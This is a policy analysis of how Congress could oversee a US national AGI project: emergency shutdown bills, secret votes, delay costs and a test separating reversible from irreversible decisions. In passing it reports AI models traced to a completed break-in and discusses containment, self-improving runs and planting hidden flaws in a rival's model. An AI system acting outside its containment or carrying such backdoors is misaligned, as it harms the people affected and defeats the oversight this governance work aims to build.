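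In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

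The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan is now rewriting the bill, partly to keep stricter state laws in force and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

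The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than Congress took to pass the bank rescue. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that operators offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, arose from a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

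None of these emergency powers would help Congress check a national AGI project. Like most of the approvals in the Sanders-Casar bill, they would belong to cabinet secretaries, whom the president can dismiss. Lieu's bill also might not cover such a project, since it applies to operators with at least $500 million of revenue from the model in the previous year.

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats have enough votes to bring bills to the House floor and pass them there, but they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House. President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, though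 he has also spoken in favour of kill switches.

This slow record is only a partial guide to how Congress would handle a request for approval. A general AI law has to settle which companies it covers and whether it displaces state law, and the president has not been asking for one. A request from a national project would concern one act that the president wanted and might fit on a single page, so it would be more like the votes of 1964 and 2001. The record is more worrying for the project's founding statute, because Congress may not manage to write approval rules before a crisis, especially if members hurriedly attach a new project to a spending bill.

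### The proposed committee

Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee on AI on 9 September 2026, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September. Luján wrote that AI was outpacing Congress's "legislative processes, committee structures, and technical capacity", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He left the committee's membership and exact jurisdiction open.

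The idea gained attention in November, when Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Hickenlooper (2026), a senator from Colorado who had not endorsed either man, wrote to both on 19 November that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked them to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee with "power and resources". Van Hollen replied three days later, promising a basic AI safety bill within 100 days and favouring a joint committee with members from both houses, as IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published the same month by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, recommended such a committee specifically because of the danger from automated AI research.

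The proposal's prospects are uncertain. Schumer, who beat Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said where he stands. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report.

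Van Hollen's committee would also leave existing committees to write the laws, so a request for approval could still pass through several of them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977 and had nine members from each house, had more power. The law required the executive to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could send bills straight to both floors. An AI committee with those powers could give both houses the same text on the same day and avoid a conference. But it might promote AI more than supervise it, as critics accused the atomic committee of doing with nuclear power. After *Chadha*, it also could not grant the approval itself.

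### What a secret vote would need

Some requests will involve secrets, such as a rival's plans or a weakness in the project's own model. Either house of Congress can debate behind closed doors, though the House has done so only four times since 1830. The text of a law is public, but it can refer to a classified annex, as the annual laws authorising intelligence spending do. Members can read the annex in a secure room and then vote in public. A rival would still learn from the vote that the project was about to do something, and might guess what.

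Members of Congress may see secret material because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. Clearances can take months, so leaders would have to choose and clear enough technically trained staff before any request arrived. Even with access, members might not read the material. Before Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in October 2002, members could read a 92-page intelligence report on Iraqi weapons. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary.

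Regular briefings before a crisis would help, because members cannot learn in an afternoon how checkpoints or safety tests work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, similarly argued that the committee's regular briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Briefing only the eight leaders who receive notice of the most sensitive covert actions would not be enough, since an approval needs a majority of both houses. A new cross-party House caucus plans to advise Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction, but it will rely on its members' contacts and has no right to inspect anything.

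Independent evaluation is harder to arrange and takes longer. METR had 78 days of access for its assessment of Anthropic and took another week to publish it. If evaluators started work only when a president sent his request, a similar study would miss a 62-day deadline. They would need to be inside the project already, with standing access to its models and records, so that they only had to update their assessment when the request came.

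The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to authorise $20 million a year, while the June draft would have provided $100 million. Even with $100 million, the centre would remain in the Commerce Department, under the president's control, so Congress would also want advice from a body that answers to it, such as the research office O'Keefe proposes.

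There is also a good case against secrecy. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to the nine private forums that Schumer held for senators in 2023, where technology executives had unusual access and neither the press nor the public could test their claims. They think the secrecy helped defeat the bills that followed, because nobody outside understood why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the talks, and one set of meetings can't show who is right. But the forums dealt with general policy, which didn't need secrecy. For an urgent approval, Congress could keep the annex secret for a fixed time, then publish it with the evaluators' advice so that voters could at least judge how carefully their members had checked.

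### Politics in single decisions

Some opponents object to any vote on individual technology decisions, however fast. In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero, an analyst at the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, attacked the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress veto export licences for AI chips. He predicted gridlock and "political volatility", and warned that allies might stop buying American components if Congress could cut off supplies at any time. He preferred hearings, classified briefings and the existing reviews.

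Later events weakened his case for existing oversight. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, some of them for two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs chairman published the records of these approvals only on 19 November. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of that chip model. Officials could still stop the sales despite the late oversight, but oversight this late could not stop the spread of model weights that had already been published.

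Arms sales offer some evidence that a rule treating Congress's silence as consent causes little delay but gives Congress little control. The president must notify Congress 30 days before most large sales and 15 days before sales to close allies, and Congress can block a sale by joint resolution. The United States is the world's largest arms exporter despite this wait, and no such resolution had blocked a sale by 2025. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump, who had already declared an emergency to skip the waiting period, vetoed them.

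Ottero's warning about politics is more persuasive. Members might trade their vote on a training run for a factory in their state, or vote with their party on a question they had not studied. Still, companies apply for many export licences, whereas a national project might ask for a handful of approvals a year, and its customers would not be foreign firms choosing between suppliers. Frequent votes would make the objection much stronger, which is a reason to reserve them for a few kinds of act.

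### Thirty days or ninety

The executive branch has also estimated how long checking a new model should take. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order also directs security agencies to build a classified test for identifying which models are covered. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework.

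The scheme is voluntary. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says the order gives the government no veto over a launch and lets the developer choose the release date. The 30 days are therefore partly a guess at what companies would tolerate, and may be too short for a thorough test. They also apply mainly to cybersecurity, which is easier to test than whether a model will behave safely while doing research on its successor.

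Judging roughly by the two limits, though, a check followed by a vote could fit into sixty days. If evaluators took the full 30 days and Congress then needed 13, as it did for the bank rescue, the decision would come on day 43. If evaluators took the draft's 90 days, it would come on day 103. Congress could save time by debating during the testing, but members would then be arguing without the results.

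### What a delay costs in lead

Supporters of acting first worry most about China. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. That month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind.

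The table shows how much of such a lead each delay would use up if American work stopped completely and Chinese work went on as before.

| Delay | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days (the 2001 vote) | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 13 days (the bank rescue) | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days (the June order) | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 62 days (the War Powers clock) | 51% | 29% | 15% |
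| 90 days (the May draft) | 74% | 42% | 21% |

A vote as quick as those in the record would use up little of even the shortest lead. Waiting 62 days would use up half of it, a loss that a president could reasonably refuse to accept several times a year. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because a vote would delay one decision while engineers continued with other work.

These figures rest on weak measurements. Epoch's estimate compares released models by their scores on public tests, and developers in both countries may have stronger models they haven't released. Distillation from American models can also raise Chinese scores and make the gap look smaller than it is. Access to chips could change the gap more than any vote. In November the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Congress was considering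 tighter limits in the defence bill.

The largest uncertainty is whether a month of delay will matter more in the future than it does now, since a self-sustaining loop could make each delay matter far more than the table suggests. Independent evaluators should therefore check the project's estimate of its lead as well as the model.

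## Sorting the decisions: which can wait for a later vote and which cannot

Whether Congress votes quickly enough depends on how soon a decision becomes permanent. The bank rescue took thirteen days, which would be soon enough to judge the withdrawal of a hosted model but far too late for a release of weights. For each decision, the test below compares the time Congress needs to vote with the time until the decision becomes permanent. The test is this reference's own synthesis, and no author cited here proposes it in this form.

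### The time test

Notify-then-ratify can work only if a decision meets both of these conditions:

1. The time to notice a mistake, report it, vote and carry out the reversal adds up to less than the reversal window.
2. The harm that remains after the reversal is tolerable.

Suppose officials open a hosted model to hospitals, and it sometimes gives dangerous advice. Doctors take 20 days to notice the pattern, the project takes 2 to report it, Congress takes 13 to vote and the operator takes 1 to cut off access, so the mistake lasts 36 days. If the hospitals can return to their old procedures at any time in the first three months, the decision meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how many patients the advice has harmed by day 36.

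The steps can overlap, because a project that reports every such decision within 48 hours does not wait for something to go wrong. Adding up the time each step takes is the cautious method, and it allows for mistakes that come to light late. A mistake found after Congress has approved the act is harder to correct, since stopping the act would take a new law that the president could veto. Ratification should therefore expire after some months, so that the president has to ask again.

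If a decision fails the test, officials have to weigh the disadvantages of waiting against the harm a vote might prevent, as in the earlier example of releasing weights.

In an invented case, the government wants to give an ally a copy of a model's weights. The copy has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a rival, which would do 300 units of harm, and Congress would stop a third of the transfers that would go wrong. Voting first therefore prevents an expected 0.1 × 300 × 1/3 = 10 units of harm. The delay does 4 units of harm, and Congress wrongly blocks one in twenty sound transfers worth 40 each, for a further expected loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8. The government should wait for the vote, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the total loss of 5.8. If the ally were under attack and the delay did 12 units of harm, the total loss would be 13.8 and the government should not wait.

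For irreversible decisions that are too urgent for a vote, Congress has only advance authorisation or a board.

### Results for each decision

The table assumes that the project reports within 48 hours and that Congress votes on day 62. The reversal windows are rough estimates, and those for laboratories and self-improving runs are the least certain.

| Decision | Time to reverse it after a No vote | Reversal window | What stays lost | Can the vote come later? |
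|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | Hours | Months or years, while checkpoints survive | Up to 62 days of lead | Yes |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | About a day | Months | Weeks of use, some customers | Yes |
| Seizing a laboratory's computers | Days | Months | Some of the company's business | Yes, if a statute allows the seizure |
| Seizing a whole laboratory | Weeks | Perhaps a month, until key staff leave | Staff and trade secrets | No |
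| Opening a hosted model | Hours | Months, until users depend on it | Answers already given, harm already done | Yes, unless the model is dangerous |
| Letting an AI system act outside the project | Minutes | Possibly minutes | Whatever it did outside | No |
| Starting a stage of a self-improving run | Hours | Unknown | Leaked methods, a rival's reaction | No |
| Sharing weights with an ally | No dependable method | Closes on delivery | Control of the copy | No |
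| Releasing weights | No dependable method | Hours at most | Control of every copy | No |
| Deleting the last copy of the weights | Months of retraining, for a similar model | Closes at once | The model itself | No |
| Attacking a rival's computers | Usually impossible | Closes at once | Lives, equipment, peace | No |

Nobody has applied the three main positions to this whole list, but their arguments lead to fairly clear conclusions.

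| Decision | Act first | Vote first | Approve in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | Stop and report | Stop, then vote before restarting | Any engineer may stop it; a board approves the restart |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Withdraw and report | Withdraw, then vote if it lasts | Withdraw for a fixed period |
| Seizing a laboratory | Seize, then seek ratification | Pass a law first | Seize only in cases a statute describes |
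| Opening a hosted model | Open, then seek ratification | Vote first on sensitive uses | Open for a fixed term after outside tests |
| Widening an AI system's permissions | Managers decide and report | Vote first if it can act outside | Board votes first |
| Starting a stage of a self-improving run | Start if a rival is close | Vote before each stage | Board supermajority before each stage |
| Sharing weights with an ally | Share in a crisis and report | Vote first | Share with named allies on set terms |
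| Releasing weights | Little reason to hurry | Vote first | Release only after set tests |
| Deleting weights | Delete if theft is imminent | Vote before destroying the last copy | Seal the weights; a board decides later |
| Attacking a rival's computers | Strike and report | Vote first, except in self-defence | Listed defensive responses only |

Under all three positions, officials can stop a run or withdraw a model at once, and can act in self-defence. None of the positions gives a strong reason to publish weights quickly. Supporters of acting first might reply that defenders need the model, as Hugging Face needed one in July when the leading American models refused to help it. But a hosted account with fewer restrictions would have met that need without giving attackers a copy of the weights.

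The real disagreements are over starting a self-improving run, seizing a laboratory and striking a rival first. In each case, supporters of acting first rely on a claim about how close a rival is. The other two camps want someone outside the president's circle to check that claim before the country commits itself.

### Orders to stop

Halting a run passes the test easily, but the War Powers Resolution's default would be dangerous here because the run would restart on day 62 if the houses were in recess or could not agree. A halt should stay in force until someone with the authority to approve a restart does so.

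A wrongly ordered halt still reduces the lead over competitors, so the statute could guarantee a decision on restarting within, for example, ten days, as long as silence does not count as approval to restart.

Halting a project can require weaker evidence than starting one. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, want a national project to be able to stop if it finds signs of a serious security breach, if technical data suggest that people could not control a superintelligence under current conditions, or if oversight is about to fail. The two run Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, and drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous. Their three triggers would make good grounds for an advance authorisation because a false alarm would only delay the project.

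Withdrawing a hosted model is fairly easy to reverse, as the return of Fable 5 after nineteen days showed. But the legal basis for ordering a withdrawal is spread across several laws. A July 2024 survey of federal powers, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), ranked export controls, the Defense Production Act and the emergency economic powers law among the more promising. It gave a lower rating to section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president close radio stations or other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. A founding statute could replace these laws with a single power to suspend a model for thirty days, after which the government would need approval to continue the suspension.

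### Orders to destroy

Deleting the last copy of a model's weights is irreversible, unlike halting the model, but officials may treat deletion as just another way of stopping it in an emergency. Engineers could train a replacement at great expense, but it would not be the same model. Investigators would also lose the best evidence of what the original could do and why it misbehaved.

Sealed storage gives most of the protection of deletion and leaves the decision whether to delete the weights for later. Engineers encrypt the weights, so that the files are useless without a secret key, and remove every unencrypted copy from the project's machines. They then divide the key into shares, using a method known since 1979. If seven custodians each hold one share and the threshold is four, any four of them can rebuild the key, but any three together learn nothing about it.

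If each custodian has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a share, the chance of losing four or more, which would destroy the model by accident, is about one in 5,000. If each custodian also has a 5 per cent chance of giving in to a thief, the chance that the thief gets four shares is the same. Real custodians' failures are less independent, particularly if they all work for one agency, so the project should choose custodians from several institutions and keep the encrypted files in at least two places.

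A project that already stores its weights in encrypted form could seal a model in minutes by withdrawing the keys from its machines. If thieves were about to reach one building, staff could wipe the copies there at once, provided a sealed copy survived elsewhere. Destroying four of the seven key shares would delete the model for good, so that step should wait for a vote or a board's approval.

Some people would still prefer to destroy the model immediately. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill, for instance, could argue that every later government would be tempted to open a sealed copy. The choice depends on whether a future government is more likely to misuse the model or to need it, for instance to study a copy that has already escaped. The risk of theft is a reason to hurry only if the model has not already been stolen.

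### A reversible step now, an irreversible step later

Officials can seal a model's weights immediately and destroy them only if they later get approval. Separating the reversible step from the irreversible one in this way also works for most of the other decisions that fail the time test.

The project can release a model in steps, as Z.AI did, and wait to publish the weights until Congress has voted. If an ally needs a model urgently, the project can run it for the ally on American servers, which can provide most of the benefit immediately. In the invented case of the ally under attack, this might reduce the harm from delay from 12 back to 4, which would make it worthwhile again to hold a vote on sharing the weights.

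There is a strong case for withholding the weights even from a trusted ally, because keeping a copy in the ally's data centre gives spies another place to steal them from. Harris and Harris note that a rival who steals the weights can erase a lead in basic training, or even pull ahead, because it adds the stolen discoveries to its own and still has its whole budget to spend. They add that the country with more computers for running models might still keep an overall lead.

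Permissions need to be divided further, by what they let an AI system reach. A system can work inside a sealed network on recorded copies of websites and software, where engineers can inspect everything it does. If the system is allowed onto the real internet, the project can cancel that permission in minutes but may notice the harm too late, as OpenAI did in July when it traced a completed break-in to its own models.

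Harris and Harris note that a project might loosen a system's containment so that it could support offensive cyber operations. A former senior intelligence executive suggested to them a kind of ombudsman who would weigh the risk before such changes, and they would have this person report directly to the project's leaders. The ombudsman would give the leaders quick advice but would not stop a leader determined to go ahead, so Hastings-Woodhouse's board vote is the stronger safeguard for any permission that lets a system act outside the project.

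Preparations for a self-improving run are reversible, so staff can secure the building, gather the data and train the next model. The irreversible risk grows when that model starts work on its successor and few people can check it, so approval should come before that point at every stage. Harris and Harris would require several leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to agree to major training decisions. This would slow down a careless project, but all of those leaders would presumably answer to the same president.

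Supporters of acting before a vote may say that seeking approval would reveal the run. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that adversaries would notice a superintelligence project anyway because of its energy use. Even with a secret annex, though, a vote could still reveal the timing of a particular stage.

Splitting a decision into steps makes the later ones harder for members to refuse once hospitals depend on hosted access or engineers have built the next model. Congress similarly found it hard to leave Theodore Roosevelt's battleships in the Pacific after he had sent them there. A first step should therefore have an early expiry date and a spending limit, and officials should not be allowed to cite its cost as a reason for taking the second.

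### Seizing a laboratory

President Truman tried something close to seizing a laboratory in 1952. On 4 April, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a national strike to begin at 12:01 am on 9 April, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He reported this to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

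Truman notified Congress faster than the War Powers Resolution would later require, but his prompt reports did not save the seizure. The Court ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days after the order and six days before a sixty-day clock starting with his report would have run out. A president who seized an AI company and voluntarily followed the War Powers timetable would likewise gain no legal authority from it, because that authority has to come from a statute or the Constitution.

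The order was easy to reverse. The secretary had asked the steel companies' presidents to run the mills for the government with the same managers and workers, and the government returned the mills as soon as it lost. The union then went on strike.

An AI laboratory depends much more than a steel foundry does on a few hundred people who can find other jobs within days. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who spent several years on the technical side of such a laboratory, calls these organisations "fickle and temperamental beasts" and warns against treating them like foundries. If the best researchers resign in the first month of a government takeover, Congress cannot return the same company in the second. It also cannot undo what officials have learned about the firm's methods.

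Commentators who expect a government takeover usually mention the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its Title II once let the government requisition materials, property and facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Production Act*), but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service testimony, 2024). *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some people still see the law as a way to "nationalize" industry.

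Title I is most of what remains. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes two powers in it. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses, but it has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

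On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act unless Anthropic dropped its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by that Friday, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) and Rozenshtein reported. Rozenshtein thought the government clearly had the power to demand priority access to the existing model. He considered the law unsettled on whether it could demand the model without the contractual restrictions. He thought its case for ordering Anthropic to retrain the model was weaker still, because courts might see a retrained model as a new product. By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Lawfare.

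None of these demands would have given the government the company itself. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate "facilities" covers a laboratory's data centres, but no court has accepted that argument for an AI company. Title I was already law in 1952, and Truman's order did not rely on any specific statute.

The power may also lapse. Congress extended most of the Act only until 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A proposed replacement, H.R. 7688, would extend it to 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and that a House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. A president can declare a national emergency himself, so this condition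 would restrain him less than it seems.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the bill would also limit government control of a material's general civilian distribution to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally reports to Congress that national defence requires it. A president could therefore control distribution for about eighteen months without a vote, nine times as long as the War Powers limit. Congress has so far guarded its control over spending more carefully than its control over compulsion. The current Act generally requires an act of Congress for a package of subsidies and purchases above $50 million, though the bill would remove that requirement.

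Two narrower laws do allow the government to take over plants. The first, from 1948, lets the president order defence goods and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses or fails to deliver them. If an order would cost more than $25 million, the president must notify both armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*. In *Youngstown*, Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman partly because the government had ignored this law's procedures. The second law lets the president take immediate possession of certain manufacturing plants during war or when war is imminent, according to CustomsMobile's *Industrial mobilization*. It is uncertain whether a model counts as a defence article, or a data centre as a manufacturing plant.

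A founding statute should split the decision in two. In an emergency, officials could order a laboratory not to delete, move or publish its weights, and could place guards and inspectors on the site, but would leave the managers and staff in place. The order would lapse after thirty days unless Congress passed a law. The government could not take ownership, replace the managers or copy the weights to its own machines until Congress had passed that law, and the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation for any property it took.

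### Attacking a rival's computers

An attack on a foreign data centre usually fails both parts of the test. Rebuilding the centre may take a year, and anyone killed in the attack cannot be brought back. Some cyber operations are easier to reverse. A system blocked by a flood of traffic recovers when the attacker stops, and an attacker who has encrypted a rival's files can hand over the key. But the rival will have learned that the United States was willing to attack, and may retaliate before Congress meets.

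Harris and Harris expect countries to sabotage one another's AI projects in a close race. They also say that planting hidden flaws in an adversary's model could prove necessary, but could provoke dangerous behaviour from the model and "runaway escalation". The harm would then spread through a system that neither government controlled. Sabotage of this kind should need Congress's approval beforehand, even if officials expect the rival never to find out.

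Self-defence is an exception because there is no time for a vote during an attack. Most of the immediate response would also be reversible. Officials need nobody's approval to protect their own systems by disconnecting machines, blocking hostile traffic, changing passwords and moving the model weights offline.

Acting on someone else's machines to stop an attack is harder to judge. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so the machine sending the hostile traffic may belong to a hospital in a neutral country. An advance authorisation could cover this if the attack is still going on, the response is limited to the machines carrying it out, and the operation ends when the attack ends. The project would still have to report within 48 hours. The authorisation would not cover bombing a data centre to slow a competing project, however alarming the intelligence.

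There is a precedent for giving such authority to people below the president. Harris and Harris report that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons, with additional checks, so that they can respond in time. They recommend that a superintelligence project also work out which decisions a small group can make on the spot and which must go to someone more accountable to voters. A cyberattack gives much less certain warning than an incoming missile, so the delegation has to be narrower.

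### Who decides what counts as reversible

If reversible acts get easier treatment, the executive will have a reason to call its acts reversible. The War Powers Resolution has already produced a similar problem. American forces began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011 and were still taking part in the NATO campaign when the resolution's sixty-day limit ran out in May. In June the Obama administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", because American forces mostly supported their allies and faced little danger. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department disagreed, but the president followed other lawyers' advice, and the campaign continued until October.

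Officials running an AI project could similarly call a public launch a "limited preview", or describe a transfer of weights to an ally as a joint evaluation. They could also call an act reversible because they can stop it. An engineer may be able to cut off an AI system's internet access in a minute, but this does not make the system's actions on the internet reversible.

The founding statute should list the decisions that most clearly cannot wait for a later vote, so that officials cannot relabel them. The list would include publishing a model's weights, giving a copy to anyone outside the project, destroying the last copy, allowing a new model to work on its successor, and attacking foreign computers except in self-defence. The statute should describe each act by its effects, because drafters cannot predict what officials will call it.

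For acts that are not on the list, the project should have to prove that it can reverse them. For instance, it could rehearse cutting off a hosted model's users or returning a run to a checkpoint, while outside evaluators timed the exercise. Any act without a successful recent rehearsal would count as irreversible. Officials would sometimes lose days or weeks waiting for a vote they did not need. But treating an irreversible act as reversible can do far more harm, so doubtful cases should go to a vote.

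Somebody also has to check that each decision is labeled correctly. Courts did this well in 1952, when the steel companies sued as soon as the government seized their mills and had a final ruling in less than two months. The companies had an obvious right to sue because they had lost their mills, but it is much less clear who could sue over a secret training run. A board can act faster than a court, though after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members.

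An office that works for Congress would be safer from dismissal by the president, but it could not block the act. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. The office could still inspect the project and report a wrong label, either publicly or in secret to both houses. Under their own rules, the houses could treat that report as a request for an immediate vote.

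The office would need to hear from the engineers directly, because an engineer who has tried the rollback may disagree with a label that sounds sensible in a manager's summary. Harris and Harris describe government officials who receive information that AI companies' policy teams have selected, while technical staff who want to talk to the government are not allowed to. They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

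The law should also count related steps together. A project that opened a model to 1,000 people and doubled the number every week would have about a million users after ten weeks. Each doubling might be easy to reverse on the day it happened, even as hospitals and firms came to depend on the model. If the statute sets a limit of 10,000 users, the project should need approval when its total passes that limit in the fourth week, whatever officials call the individual steps.
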